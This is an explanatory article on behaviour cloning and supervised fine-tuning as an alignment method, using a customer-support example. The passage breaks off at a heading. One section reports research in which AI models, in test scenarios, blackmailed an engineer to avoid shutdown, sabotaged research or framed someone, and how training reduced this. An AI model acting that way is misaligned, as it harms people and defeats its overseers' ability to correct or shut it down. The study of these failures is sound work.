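# Behaviour cloning as an alignment objective: what copying human demonstrations can and cannot teach an interactive AI system

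## Copying recorded behaviour and the likelihood objective

Behaviour cloning trains a machine learning model to act as a demonstrator did in recorded examples. The demonstrator is usually a person who does the task well, but can be another AI system. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions, without using any score of success or failure. Engineers first used the method to steer vehicles and control machinery. Its best-known use now is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the method to a pretrained language model (one that has already learned to continue text from a very large general collection), using prompts paired with demonstrated responses.

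Developers use supervised fine-tuning both to teach a model skills and to align it, which means making it behave as people want. The same training can be used for a model that answers one question and a model that talks with somebody for an hour. Whether it suits both equally well is less clear, and depends on what the training measures.

### A support chat and its parts

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant for its customer support chat and has several years of chats handled by one experienced human agent. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, name dialogues between expert support agents and customers as an existing source of demonstrations.

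The agent is the demonstrator, and the customer is her partner, whose responses help to decide how the chat goes. The history at any point is everything the two have said and done so far, and her next reply is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent has one even if she has never thought about it. For example, when a customer opens by writing that he cannot log in, she sends a password-reset link in 70% of cases, asks which device he is using in 20%, and passes him to a colleague in 10%. A trajectory is the full record of one chat, with everybody's messages in order. Behaviour cloning turns a set of trajectories into a new policy, the copy.

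The logs contain no reward, meaning a number that scores how well things went. The company does care about outcomes that a reward could score, such as whether the customer got back into his account, how long it took, and whether he had to write again the next day. Such a score is an interaction reward, because it depends on what both parties did during the chat. A policy's expected reward is the average reward it earns when it does the acting itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the learning problem in terms of expected reward. The learner receives trajectories without rewards and must minimise the gap between the demonstrator's expected reward and the copy's, on a reward function it never observes. The demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The target is to do about as well as the agent in the logs, under whatever reward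 function applies.

People treat copying as an alignment objective because it doesn't require a written reward. A company building an assistant cannot write down the reward it wants. If it rewarded short chats, it could get an assistant that hurries people off, and if it rewarded thanks, one that flatters them. Foster and colleagues observe that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate the desired behaviour but hard to design a reward function that elicits it. Sun and van der Schaar note that a language model's reward is supposed to represent what users intend, which nobody can access directly. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstrated response apologises, mentions unexpected difficulties and offers a new deadline, without anyone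 having to define politeness. Behaviour cloning uses examples of the desired conduct in place of a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from such examples, but tries to infer the reward from them. The argument that a copy of a careful person should be about as safe as the person starts from them too.

### From road following to chat assistants

Histories of behaviour cloning usually trace the method to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. He planned to train it on a human's driving but had not yet done so.

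By about 1990, Pomerleau had trained a neural network to steer a van by copying a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* calls this training "on-the-fly". The input was the latest camera image, and the desired output was the person's steering direction at that moment. After five minutes of human driving at about four miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of twenty. Pomerleau also noticed that because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the records contain no examples of getting back to it. This was an early case of what the field now calls distribution shift. To supply the missing examples, he shifted and rotated each image to produce fourteen more in which the van appeared to be off course, and corrected the steering direction to match.

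The name came from a different group. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit Donald Michie with proposing the method and calling it "behavioural cloning". The motive they report is close to the one in the support example. Skilled operators find it hard to put what they know into words, so asking them for rules works badly, but they can be recorded at work without having to explain anything.

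*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment in which three people each flew a flight simulator thirty times along a set route, from take-off to landing, while the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. A program then built decision trees that mapped the state of the aircraft to a setting of the controls. Because each pilot flew the same plan differently, the researchers kept the pilots' data separate and produced one autopilot for each. The autopilots worked, although they had no representation of goals, only rules leading from situations to actions. Bain and Sammut linked this to the autopilots' brittleness, as they could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded experience.

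Researchers have also used this method to train language models for conversation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict internet text, and trained it further in three steps. First, they hired about forty contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked several of the model's outputs, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Third, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes those that the reward model scores highly more probable.

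Contractors preferred the responses of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and they liked the responses better again after reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN, using roughly a million examples from each. These versions were preferred to the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations only 27% and 30% of the time, respectively. The training method was the same and there was far more data, but the examples showed the wrong behaviour, mostly short answers to classification and comprehension questions, which customers seldom asked for.

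Since then the copying stage has grown much larger. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, put current datasets for supervised fine-tuning at up to hundreds of billions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and compare the volume of all training after pretraining to that of GPT-3's entire pretraining. They also tested how much copying can teach without any pretraining. A randomly initialised model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on worked solutions, scored 43% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard school mathematics contest. So demonstrations can teach skill as well as style, although solving contest problems doesn't involve interacting with anyone.

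Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations comes at different points in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, before merging the experts into one model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that the published recipe for the earlier DeepSeek-R1 alternates the two methods, and summarises their roles as imitation for form and reinforcement for judgment. That summary is probably too simple, since *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open training recipe with 9 million demonstration samples, states that the supervised stage "is not merely a warm-up" and should already yield a competitive model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports applying supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning in three of its six models.

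Some demonstrations now come from other language models instead of people. *K2-Horizon* took its demonstrations for this stage primarily from two other language models, and for part of the training kept all of them, including those that reached a wrong answer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports a mixture of synthetic and human-generated data. When the demonstrator is a model, whether copying transmits the wanted conduct depends on how that model was trained, and several rounds of copying may separate the new model from the people whose conduct it was meant to reflect.

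### The objective

Write h for a history, a for the action the demonstrator took there, and π(a | h) for the probability that the model gives to that action. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

average over the recorded pairs (h, a) of −log π(a | h).

The quantity inside the average is the log loss, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gave the agent's actual reply a probability of 1, the loss on that pair is 0. At a probability of one half the loss is 0.69 nats, and at 1% it is 4.6, so the loss rises steeply as the probability of the actual reply approaches zero.

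A language model computes the probability of a reply one token at a time. The probability of the whole reply is the probability of its first token given the history, times the probability of the second given the history and the first, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.36, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02 nats. Sun and van der Schaar use this to show that supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning in the strict sense. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and training is a series of classification problems in which the right answer is the token the demonstrator wrote.

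Two details of the computation matter for interactive systems. First, during training the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's own earlier tokens, and it continues from its own text only once it is in use. Second, the loss counts only the demonstrator's side of the conversation. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which covers training models for office work, the context includes the user's messages and the results of software tools, but the loss excludes them. *Rufus-Air* does the same, and 23.5 million of the 66.7 million conversational turns in its data contribute to the loss. The copy of the support agent therefore reads everything the customers wrote but is never trained to predict what a customer will write next.

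Pretraining minimises the same log loss over documents collected from the internet, as Zeng and colleagues set out. Ouyang and colleagues called that objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes whose text the model predicts, so everything it teaches about good conduct has to come from the choice of demonstrations.

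What does a perfect score look like? Fix one history and let D(a | h) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a there. Over many recorded chats, the average loss at that history approaches

−Σ D(a | h) log π(a | h),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. Adding and subtracting Σ D(a | h) log D(a | h) splits it in two:

−Σ D(a | h) log D(a | h) + Σ D(a | h) log [D(a | h) / π(a | h)].

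The first term is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how variable her behaviour is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator to the copy, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies give every action the same probability. Since the model affects only the second term, minimising the loss means minimising this divergence.

In the example of the customer who cannot log in, the agent's three replies have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Suppose that a model assigns them 60%, 30% and 10%.

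| Reply | Agent | Model | Loss when the agent gives this reply | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a reset link | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.358 |
| Asks which device | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.241 |
| Passes to a colleague | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.829 |

A model that matched the agent exactly would have an average loss of 0.802 nats, which is her entropy. The remaining 0.027 of the 0.829 loss is the KL divergence. A raw loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the demonstrator's entropy. Here 0.829 is close to perfect, but if the agent always sent the reset link, her entropy would be zero and a loss of 0.829 would mean the model gave that reply a probability of only 44%. A model that reached the minimum loss would also reproduce her habits at the same rates. If a third of her transfers to a colleague happen because she wants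 to go to lunch, the model would make those transfers too.

Sun and van der Schaar prove a companion result for whole responses. Minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over complete responses gives exactly the token-by-token objective, so nothing is lost by training on one token at a time. The direction of the divergence matters because the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, but rises only slightly if it gives a little probability to things she never does. Models trained this way therefore tend to cover everything in the data, which researchers call mass-covering behaviour, and to give some probability to behaviour outside it.

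### Equal losses, unequal costs

The loss does not depend on what the spill contains. For example, two copies of the support agent might each multiply the probabilities of her three replies by 0.99, giving 69.3%, 19.8% and 9.9%, and put the remaining 1% on a fourth reply that she never gives. In the first copy, the fourth reply repeats the greeting. In the second, it tells the customer to delete his account and open a new one, which destroys his order history. We can assign this last reply a harm of 100 units and all the others a harm of zero.

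| Policy | Reply outside the agent's repertoire | Average loss (nats) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent herself | none | 0.802 | 0 |
| Model with 60/30/10 | none | 0.829 | 0 |
| First copy | 1%, repeats the greeting | 0.812 | 0 |
| Second copy | 1%, deletes the account | 0.812 | 1 |

The two copies have exactly the same loss because the loss depends only on the probabilities of replies that appear in the records, and both copies give those replies the same probabilities. Another million chats with the same agent would not separate them, because she would never give either of the odd replies. More training may well shrink the stray 1%, but nothing in the formula would shrink it faster in the copy where it does damage. Worse, the table shows that the copy that occasionally deletes accounts has a lower loss than the 60/30/10 model, which never does, so a developer choosing between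 them on log loss would pick the dangerous one.

A low loss does limit how often a copy gives replies that the demonstrator never gives. If the copy puts a share ε of its probability on such replies, its KL divergence is at least −log(1 − ε), which is slightly more than ε. A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows at most about 1% of them. To limit the expected harm as well, we need to know how bad the worst reply can be, and the records don't contain that information. If the worst reply does 100 units of harm, the expected harm at this turn is at most about 1 unit, which is almost exactly the second copy's level. If the worst reply could do a million units, the same loss would allow an expected harm of about ten thousand. Foster and colleagues assume a ceiling of this sort, with the total reward of a trajectory between 0 and a fixed number R, and their guarantee is multiplied by R.

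The average also covers only recorded histories, so two models can score equally on the records and behave differently elsewhere. Pomerleau encountered this problem with a network that learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. When he examined its internal units, he found that it had been steering mainly by the ditch.

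InstructGPT's fine-tuned models kept improving in quality after their loss began to worsen. Ouyang and colleagues measured the models' log loss on demonstrations held back from training, and it stopped improving after one pass through the data and then got worse. They still trained for sixteen passes, because the reward model's scores and the ratings from human judges kept improving with more training. They used the reward model's score to choose which version of the model to keep.

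## What the objective assumes about the demonstrator

Ouyang and colleagues could check their models against human ratings, but a developer who has only demonstrations has to rely on whoever produced them. For the support company, six things must be true of the agent and her logs, and training will run normally even if one of them is false.

| What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
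| She handles chats well | The copy handles them badly, about as often as she does |
| She sees only what the copy will see | The copy learns replies that rested on information it lacks, such as a note on her second screen |
| The copy will do the same job | The copy behaves like a support agent where the company wanted, say, an adviser to its support agents |
| The model can represent her policy | Training settles on the closest policy the model can express, which may be much worse than hers |
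| The logs show what she really did | The copy learns the logging errors as if they were replies |
| Future chats resemble the recorded ones | The copy has to act in situations that its training did not cover |

A demonstrator who knows more can be worse to learn from. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) reports that, in a planning problem, computer-generated experts with full information tended to give worse supervision than experts who had to plan for several possible futures. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) challenges the condition about the job, arguing that an assistant should complement the person it works with instead of emulating them. Foster and colleagues assume for their main results that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy.

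### Good demonstrators and hidden rewards

Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on the agent being good at her job, because it is only relative to her results. If she gets customers back into their accounts in 30% of chats, a good copy will do so in about 30% too. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, similarly says that the wider family of imitation learning methods generally doesn't aim to outperform the expert.

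Alignment requires a good demonstrator, but the objective measures only how faithful the copy is. A faithful copy of an agent who talks customers out of refunds they are owed therefore counts as a success. The developer has to judge who is worth copying, so a company that cannot write down what makes a good chat must still recognise someone who conducts them well. That is probably easier than writing down the criteria, but it can still go wrong. A manager who picks the agent with the best customer ratings may pick the one who flatters customers most, and the copy will then flatter them too, even though no one wrote a reward for flattery.

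Inverse reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption, that people act nearly optimally for a hidden reward. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. As β rises from zero to infinity, the person goes from choosing at random to always choosing the best action (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this is also the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with β fixed.

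With β = 1, the agent's 70/20/10 split between the reset link, the question about the device and the transfer implies that the reward of the link exceeds that of the question by log(0.70/0.20), or 1.25, and that of the transfer by log(0.70/0.10), or 1.95. With β = 2, the gaps are half as large. If the theory were true, these numbers would be more useful than a copy of the agent's behaviour, because a system that knew the reward could send the best reply every time. But if the agent made a third of those transfers to go to lunch, a method that treats them all as attempts to help the customer will overestimate the reward of transferring by log 1.5, or about 0.41, with β = 1.

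*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses two difficulties with inferring rewards in this way. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so even a perfect record of that behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. The method also needs a theory of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and every simple theory is wrong in places. For example, most of this work assumes that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong theory led to large errors in the inferred reward.

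Learning the theory from the same records doesn't solve the problem either. As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that looks for the simplest joint account of a person's reward and her mistakes. One such solution is that the support agent wants to do everything she does, including the lunch transfers, and never makes a mistake.

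*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person did not care about something or was not paying attention to it. An agent who never mentions backup codes may think them useless or may have forgotten them. The paper proposes giving demonstrators explanations that prompt them for corrective examples. Inexperience adds to the ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning, where the observer knows only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can then learn only which action she prefers in each state, and nothing more about the structure of her preferences.

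Behaviour cloning avoids all this because it doesn't need to explain why she acts as she does. It copies the lunch transfers, but a wrongly inferred reward can do more harm, because a system that optimises it may take the error much further than the person ever did. A false assumption can still be useful. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats demonstrated responses as near-optimal for a hidden reward and alternates between estimating that reward and training the language model on it. Using only demonstrations, this method produced models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that compared favourably with ordinary supervised fine-tuning when ChatGPT judged the responses. Skalse and Abate remark that if the aim is only to imitate well, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator really wanted.

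### Demonstrators who disagree

Most datasets mix the work of many people, who don't all do the same thing. Suppose three annotators write equal numbers of replies to customers who ask for a refund just after the deadline, and the right reply under the company's rules is to offer store credit.

| Reply | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers store credit (right) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
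| Refuses | 40% | 0% | 35% | 25% |
| Gives a full refund | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The policy with the lowest log loss is the average of the three demonstrators' policies, and none of the demonstrators behaves like that average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a copy cannot have a higher expected reward than its best demonstrator. Expected reward is an average over replies, so the averaged policy's reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the largest of them. In this example, the copy is right 50% of the time and annotator A 60%. The result assumes that all demonstrators face the same questions and contribute equally.

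In a longer chat, the copy averages over annotators as well as replies. It conditions on the chat history, including its own earlier messages. Once it has refused a refund, annotator B's weight falls to zero, because B never refuses, and a perfect copy's next message follows A's habits with a weight of 53% (0.40 out of 0.75) and C's with 47%. As the chat goes on, the copy behaves more and more like one annotator, although the next customer may get another. A company that hoped to get one consistent policy from its annotators instead gets a policy that varies between chats, as if each customer were assigned an annotator at random.

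### Copies that beat their demonstrators

The ceiling applies to a copy that samples replies at the learned probabilities. Developers often sample at a lower temperature instead. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where the temperature τ is below 1, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy in the table offers store credit 67% of the time, which is more often than annotator A does. At 0.25 it does so 89% of the time, and near zero the rate approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Each annotator is often wrong, but their errors differ, so the right reply gets the most votes.

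Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. The training data came from about a billion Lichess games, written out as text, and each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models had 50 million parameters and were given neither the rules nor a view of the board. The researchers then rated each model by playing it against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, with 100 games at each level. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

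Lowering the temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by making reasonable moves for a while and then blundering. Different players blunder differently, so a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

The model trained on chess games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough, and the stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions. Random mistakes may roughly explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but apparently not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

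Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform the people it copies. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts supplied by simulated experts, which let them control what each expert knew. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This works like a majority vote, so it fails when experts share misconceptions, but a model can still do well if experts write more about what they know. When they did, and there were enough of them, accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A support company already gets some of this benefit if its billing specialist takes the billing chats.

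The hardest questions required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, so no single expert could answer them. The copy got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a copy can combine what its demonstrators know, although it did so unreliably in this experiment.

Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, so it removes mistakes that they make separately but entrenches habits that most of them share. This helps in chess, where all the players want to win and a rating measures how well they do it, but it can do harm when the model is copying conduct. Suppose every annotator flatters the customer in 60% of replies. At normal temperature the copy also flatters 60% of the time, but near zero temperature it always does, which makes it worse than every person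 it learned from. Or suppose seven of twelve annotators would refuse a late refund and five would grant it, because they disagree about what is fair. Near zero temperature, the copy always refuses, even though the annotators were almost evenly split.

Another way to outperform imperfect demonstrators is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, partly because records of imperfect behaviour are easier to get. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

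### When many answers are correct

A customer's question may have thousands of acceptable answers, and the company needs only one of them. Log loss also rewards the model for predicting which acceptable answer this particular agent would write. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood (another name for minimising log loss) can fail for this reason even when good answers are easy to learn.

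One of their constructions has a single question and two candidate rulebooks for what counts as a correct answer. Rulebook 1 allows ten answers and rulebook 2 allows eleven, but they share only one, which is to send the reset link. Rulebook 2 is the true one, and the agent always sends the link. The learner chooses between two policies, one for each rulebook, and each policy picks at random from the answers its rulebook allows.

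The link has a probability of 1/10 under the first policy and 1/11 under the second. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the first policy, which is based on the wrong rulebook and gives an unacceptable answer nine times out of ten. More data makes the problem worse. After 100 demonstrations, the wrong policy is about 14,000 times as likely as the other. With longer rulebooks, the share of correct answers can be arbitrarily close to zero.

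Neither policy describes the agent, whose rule is "always send the link", but maximum likelihood can fail even when the learner could choose the agent's own policy. Joshi and colleagues show this with a learner that may choose any policy that obeys either of two rulebooks. There are two possible answers, A and B. The true rulebook allows only A, the other allows both, and the agent always answers A. A policy that answers A to every question in the records and B to every new question obeys the looser rulebook and fits the records perfectly, so maximum likelihood does not rule it out. If nearly all future questions are new, that policy is nearly always wrong. A real neural network would probably still answer A to new questions, because networks tend to extend simple patterns, but that result would come from how the network generalises and is not guaranteed by the objective.

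The usual theoretical guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the reward belongs to a limited set, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They prove that this assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrator always answers correctly. It is also more plausible for many tasks. For example, it is easier to describe what makes a proof correct than to describe exactly how a particular student would write one.

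Their alternative learner gives every candidate rulebook a weight of 1. For each question, it scores every possible answer by adding up the weights of the rulebooks that allow it, then gives the answer with the highest total. After it receives a demonstration, it sets the weight of every rulebook that forbids the demonstrated answer to zero, and doubles the weight of every rulebook that allows the demonstrated answer but forbids the learner's own. The other weights stay the same. In both constructions above, this learner answers correctly from the start, because the agent's answer is the only one that both rulebooks allow.

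With N candidate rulebooks, the total weight starts at N and never rises. The learner chooses the answer allowed by the greatest combined weight of rulebooks, so the rulebooks that forbid the demonstration lose at least as much weight as the doubling rulebooks gain. Because the demonstrations are correct, the true rulebook's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed N, so M is at most log₂N. With a million rulebooks, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it has made one. A plain majority vote among the surviving rulebooks could make nearly half a million mistakes.

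This method still needs a good demonstrator, because a single wrong demonstration would eliminate the true rulebook. A version for fallible demonstrators needs more data and guarantees only about the same performance as theirs. The method is also not ready to replace supervised fine-tuning. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. The analysis also treats a whole response as one action, and it extends to several steps only if each action has a fixed consequence, which is not true of a conversation with a customer.

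### New situations and the reasons behind an action

Nobody can record a demonstration for every situation that a general assistant will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how models behave in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. It builds on earlier Anthropic research in which AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in training. Nearly all of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

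Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of demonstrations and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three test scenarios designed to elicit those behaviours.

| Demonstrations added | Tokens | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, the assistant doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
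| Similar dilemmas, the assistant also reasons about its ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising because in all of the roughly 10,000 transcripts the assistant declined a temptation very like those in the test, yet the model still gave in about two thirds as often as before. To get the better versions, the researchers generated responses with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bait. Differences in the number of transcripts don't explain the result, since it held in a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in every set.

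All of this is still behaviour cloning, and only the content of the demonstrations changed. A transcript in which the assistant just does its work fits many policies, including one that resists this temptation but no others. Written reasons rule out some of those policies, much as an explanation from the support agent would settle whether she had forgotten about backup codes. These are reasons the model wrote for the user, since its private reasoning was switched off in these datasets.

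The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better responses. The added instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, and the result from the advice data depended heavily on the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The demonstrator was Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved in the tests 22% of the time. With instructions and a chance to revise, it behaved better than it did on average, and copying that behaviour made the improvement last.

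The advice data also generalised best. In those chats the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they look little like the test, yet the model trained on them did best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in the audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who trains a model to copy good conduct in a known test case and then reruns the test learns very little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

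Kutasov and colleagues also had some success without demonstrations. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chats with the same content. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

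## Demonstrators who know more than the model

Suppose a support agent has a second screen that shows why a customer's account is locked. In 60% of cases the password has expired, and in the other 40% the company has blocked the account because it suspects fraud. The agent reads the reason and tells the customer. The logs contain only the chat, so a model trained to copy her replies has to write them without seeing the screen.

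### Confident guesses

Since at least 2021, researchers have argued that copying makes a model in this position miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match what it knows. The argument goes like this:

1. The demonstrator's replies depend on facts that she knows and the history doesn't contain.
2. The policy with the lowest log loss gives each reply the frequency it has among records with the same history, whatever was on her screen at the time.
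3. Sampling from that policy is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then replying as she would if the guess were true.
4. She sounds certain because she has read the screen, and for the same reason she rarely stops to check. The copy sounds just as certain and checks just as rarely, but it is guessing.

In symbols, if k is the fact on the screen, the best copy follows π(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) D(a | h, k), summed over the possible facts. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for language models that learn from a teacher model that has extra information.

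The copy therefore tells 60% of locked-out customers that their password has expired and 40% that the company suspects fraud, regardless of which is true, so it is wrong 48% of the time. Always giving the more common reason would be wrong only 40% of the time, and saying it needs to look up the reason would mislead nobody. Log loss penalises both alternatives because the agent gives the fraud explanation in 40% of the records and never writes that she needs to look.

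The developer gets no warning of this, because the lowest possible loss on these replies is 0.67 nats whether the agent reads a second screen or has no such screen and picks a reason at random. The developer therefore can't use log loss to tell an agent who acts on hidden knowledge from one who is inconsistent. A larger model learns more general facts, so the part of the gap due to general knowledge may shrink, but the screen's contents are still missing from its input.

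The same thing happens when the demonstrator has more ability instead of more information. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely opens a calculator, and a model that copies her will open it just as rarely, even if it is worse at arithmetic. If the model is better at arithmetic than she is, it will use the calculator more than it needs to, which wastes time but is less dangerous. The same model can use tools too little in some subjects and too much in others.

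Robots have this problem too. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who walks around an obstacle the robot can't see. The robot then learns to make the detour even when there is no obstacle. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the learner may need to explore, which an informed demonstrator never does.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that sees only the next cell should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. Instead, it learns to average the teacher's actions over the two possible goal positions, so it steps left or right with equal probability. If the corridor has ten cells on each side, this student needs 81 steps on average to see one end, when walking in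 one direction would take nine.

A student that remembers its own steps has a different problem. The teacher never turns round, so every demonstration that starts with a step to the right continues to the right. The student learns to keep going right after its own first step to the right, even though it doesn't know where the goal is.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses this second problem with a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

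The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts the prize with probability 1. This follows from Bayes' rule:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

Each product multiplies the probability of an arrangement by the probability that the expert would open box 1 under that arrangement.

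Now the model plays the game itself. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and this choice becomes part of the history. The same calculation again gives the prize a probability of 1, whichever box the model picked, but half the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written do(open box 1). The do-operator marks an action that was set without regard to its usual causes. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's did not, so the probability that the expert would open box 1 has no place in the calculation. Only the original probability of the arrangement is left:

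P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

The model should then predict the prize with probability 1/2, because a model should not treat the fact that it took an action as evidence. It can learn from the action's results, such as the contents of the box once it is open.

Choosing the right calculation requires knowing what causes what. If the host put the prize in whichever box the player named, naming box 1 would be good evidence that the prize is there, and the first calculation would be correct. The records of this game and the earlier one could be identical.

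### Earlier statements as false evidence

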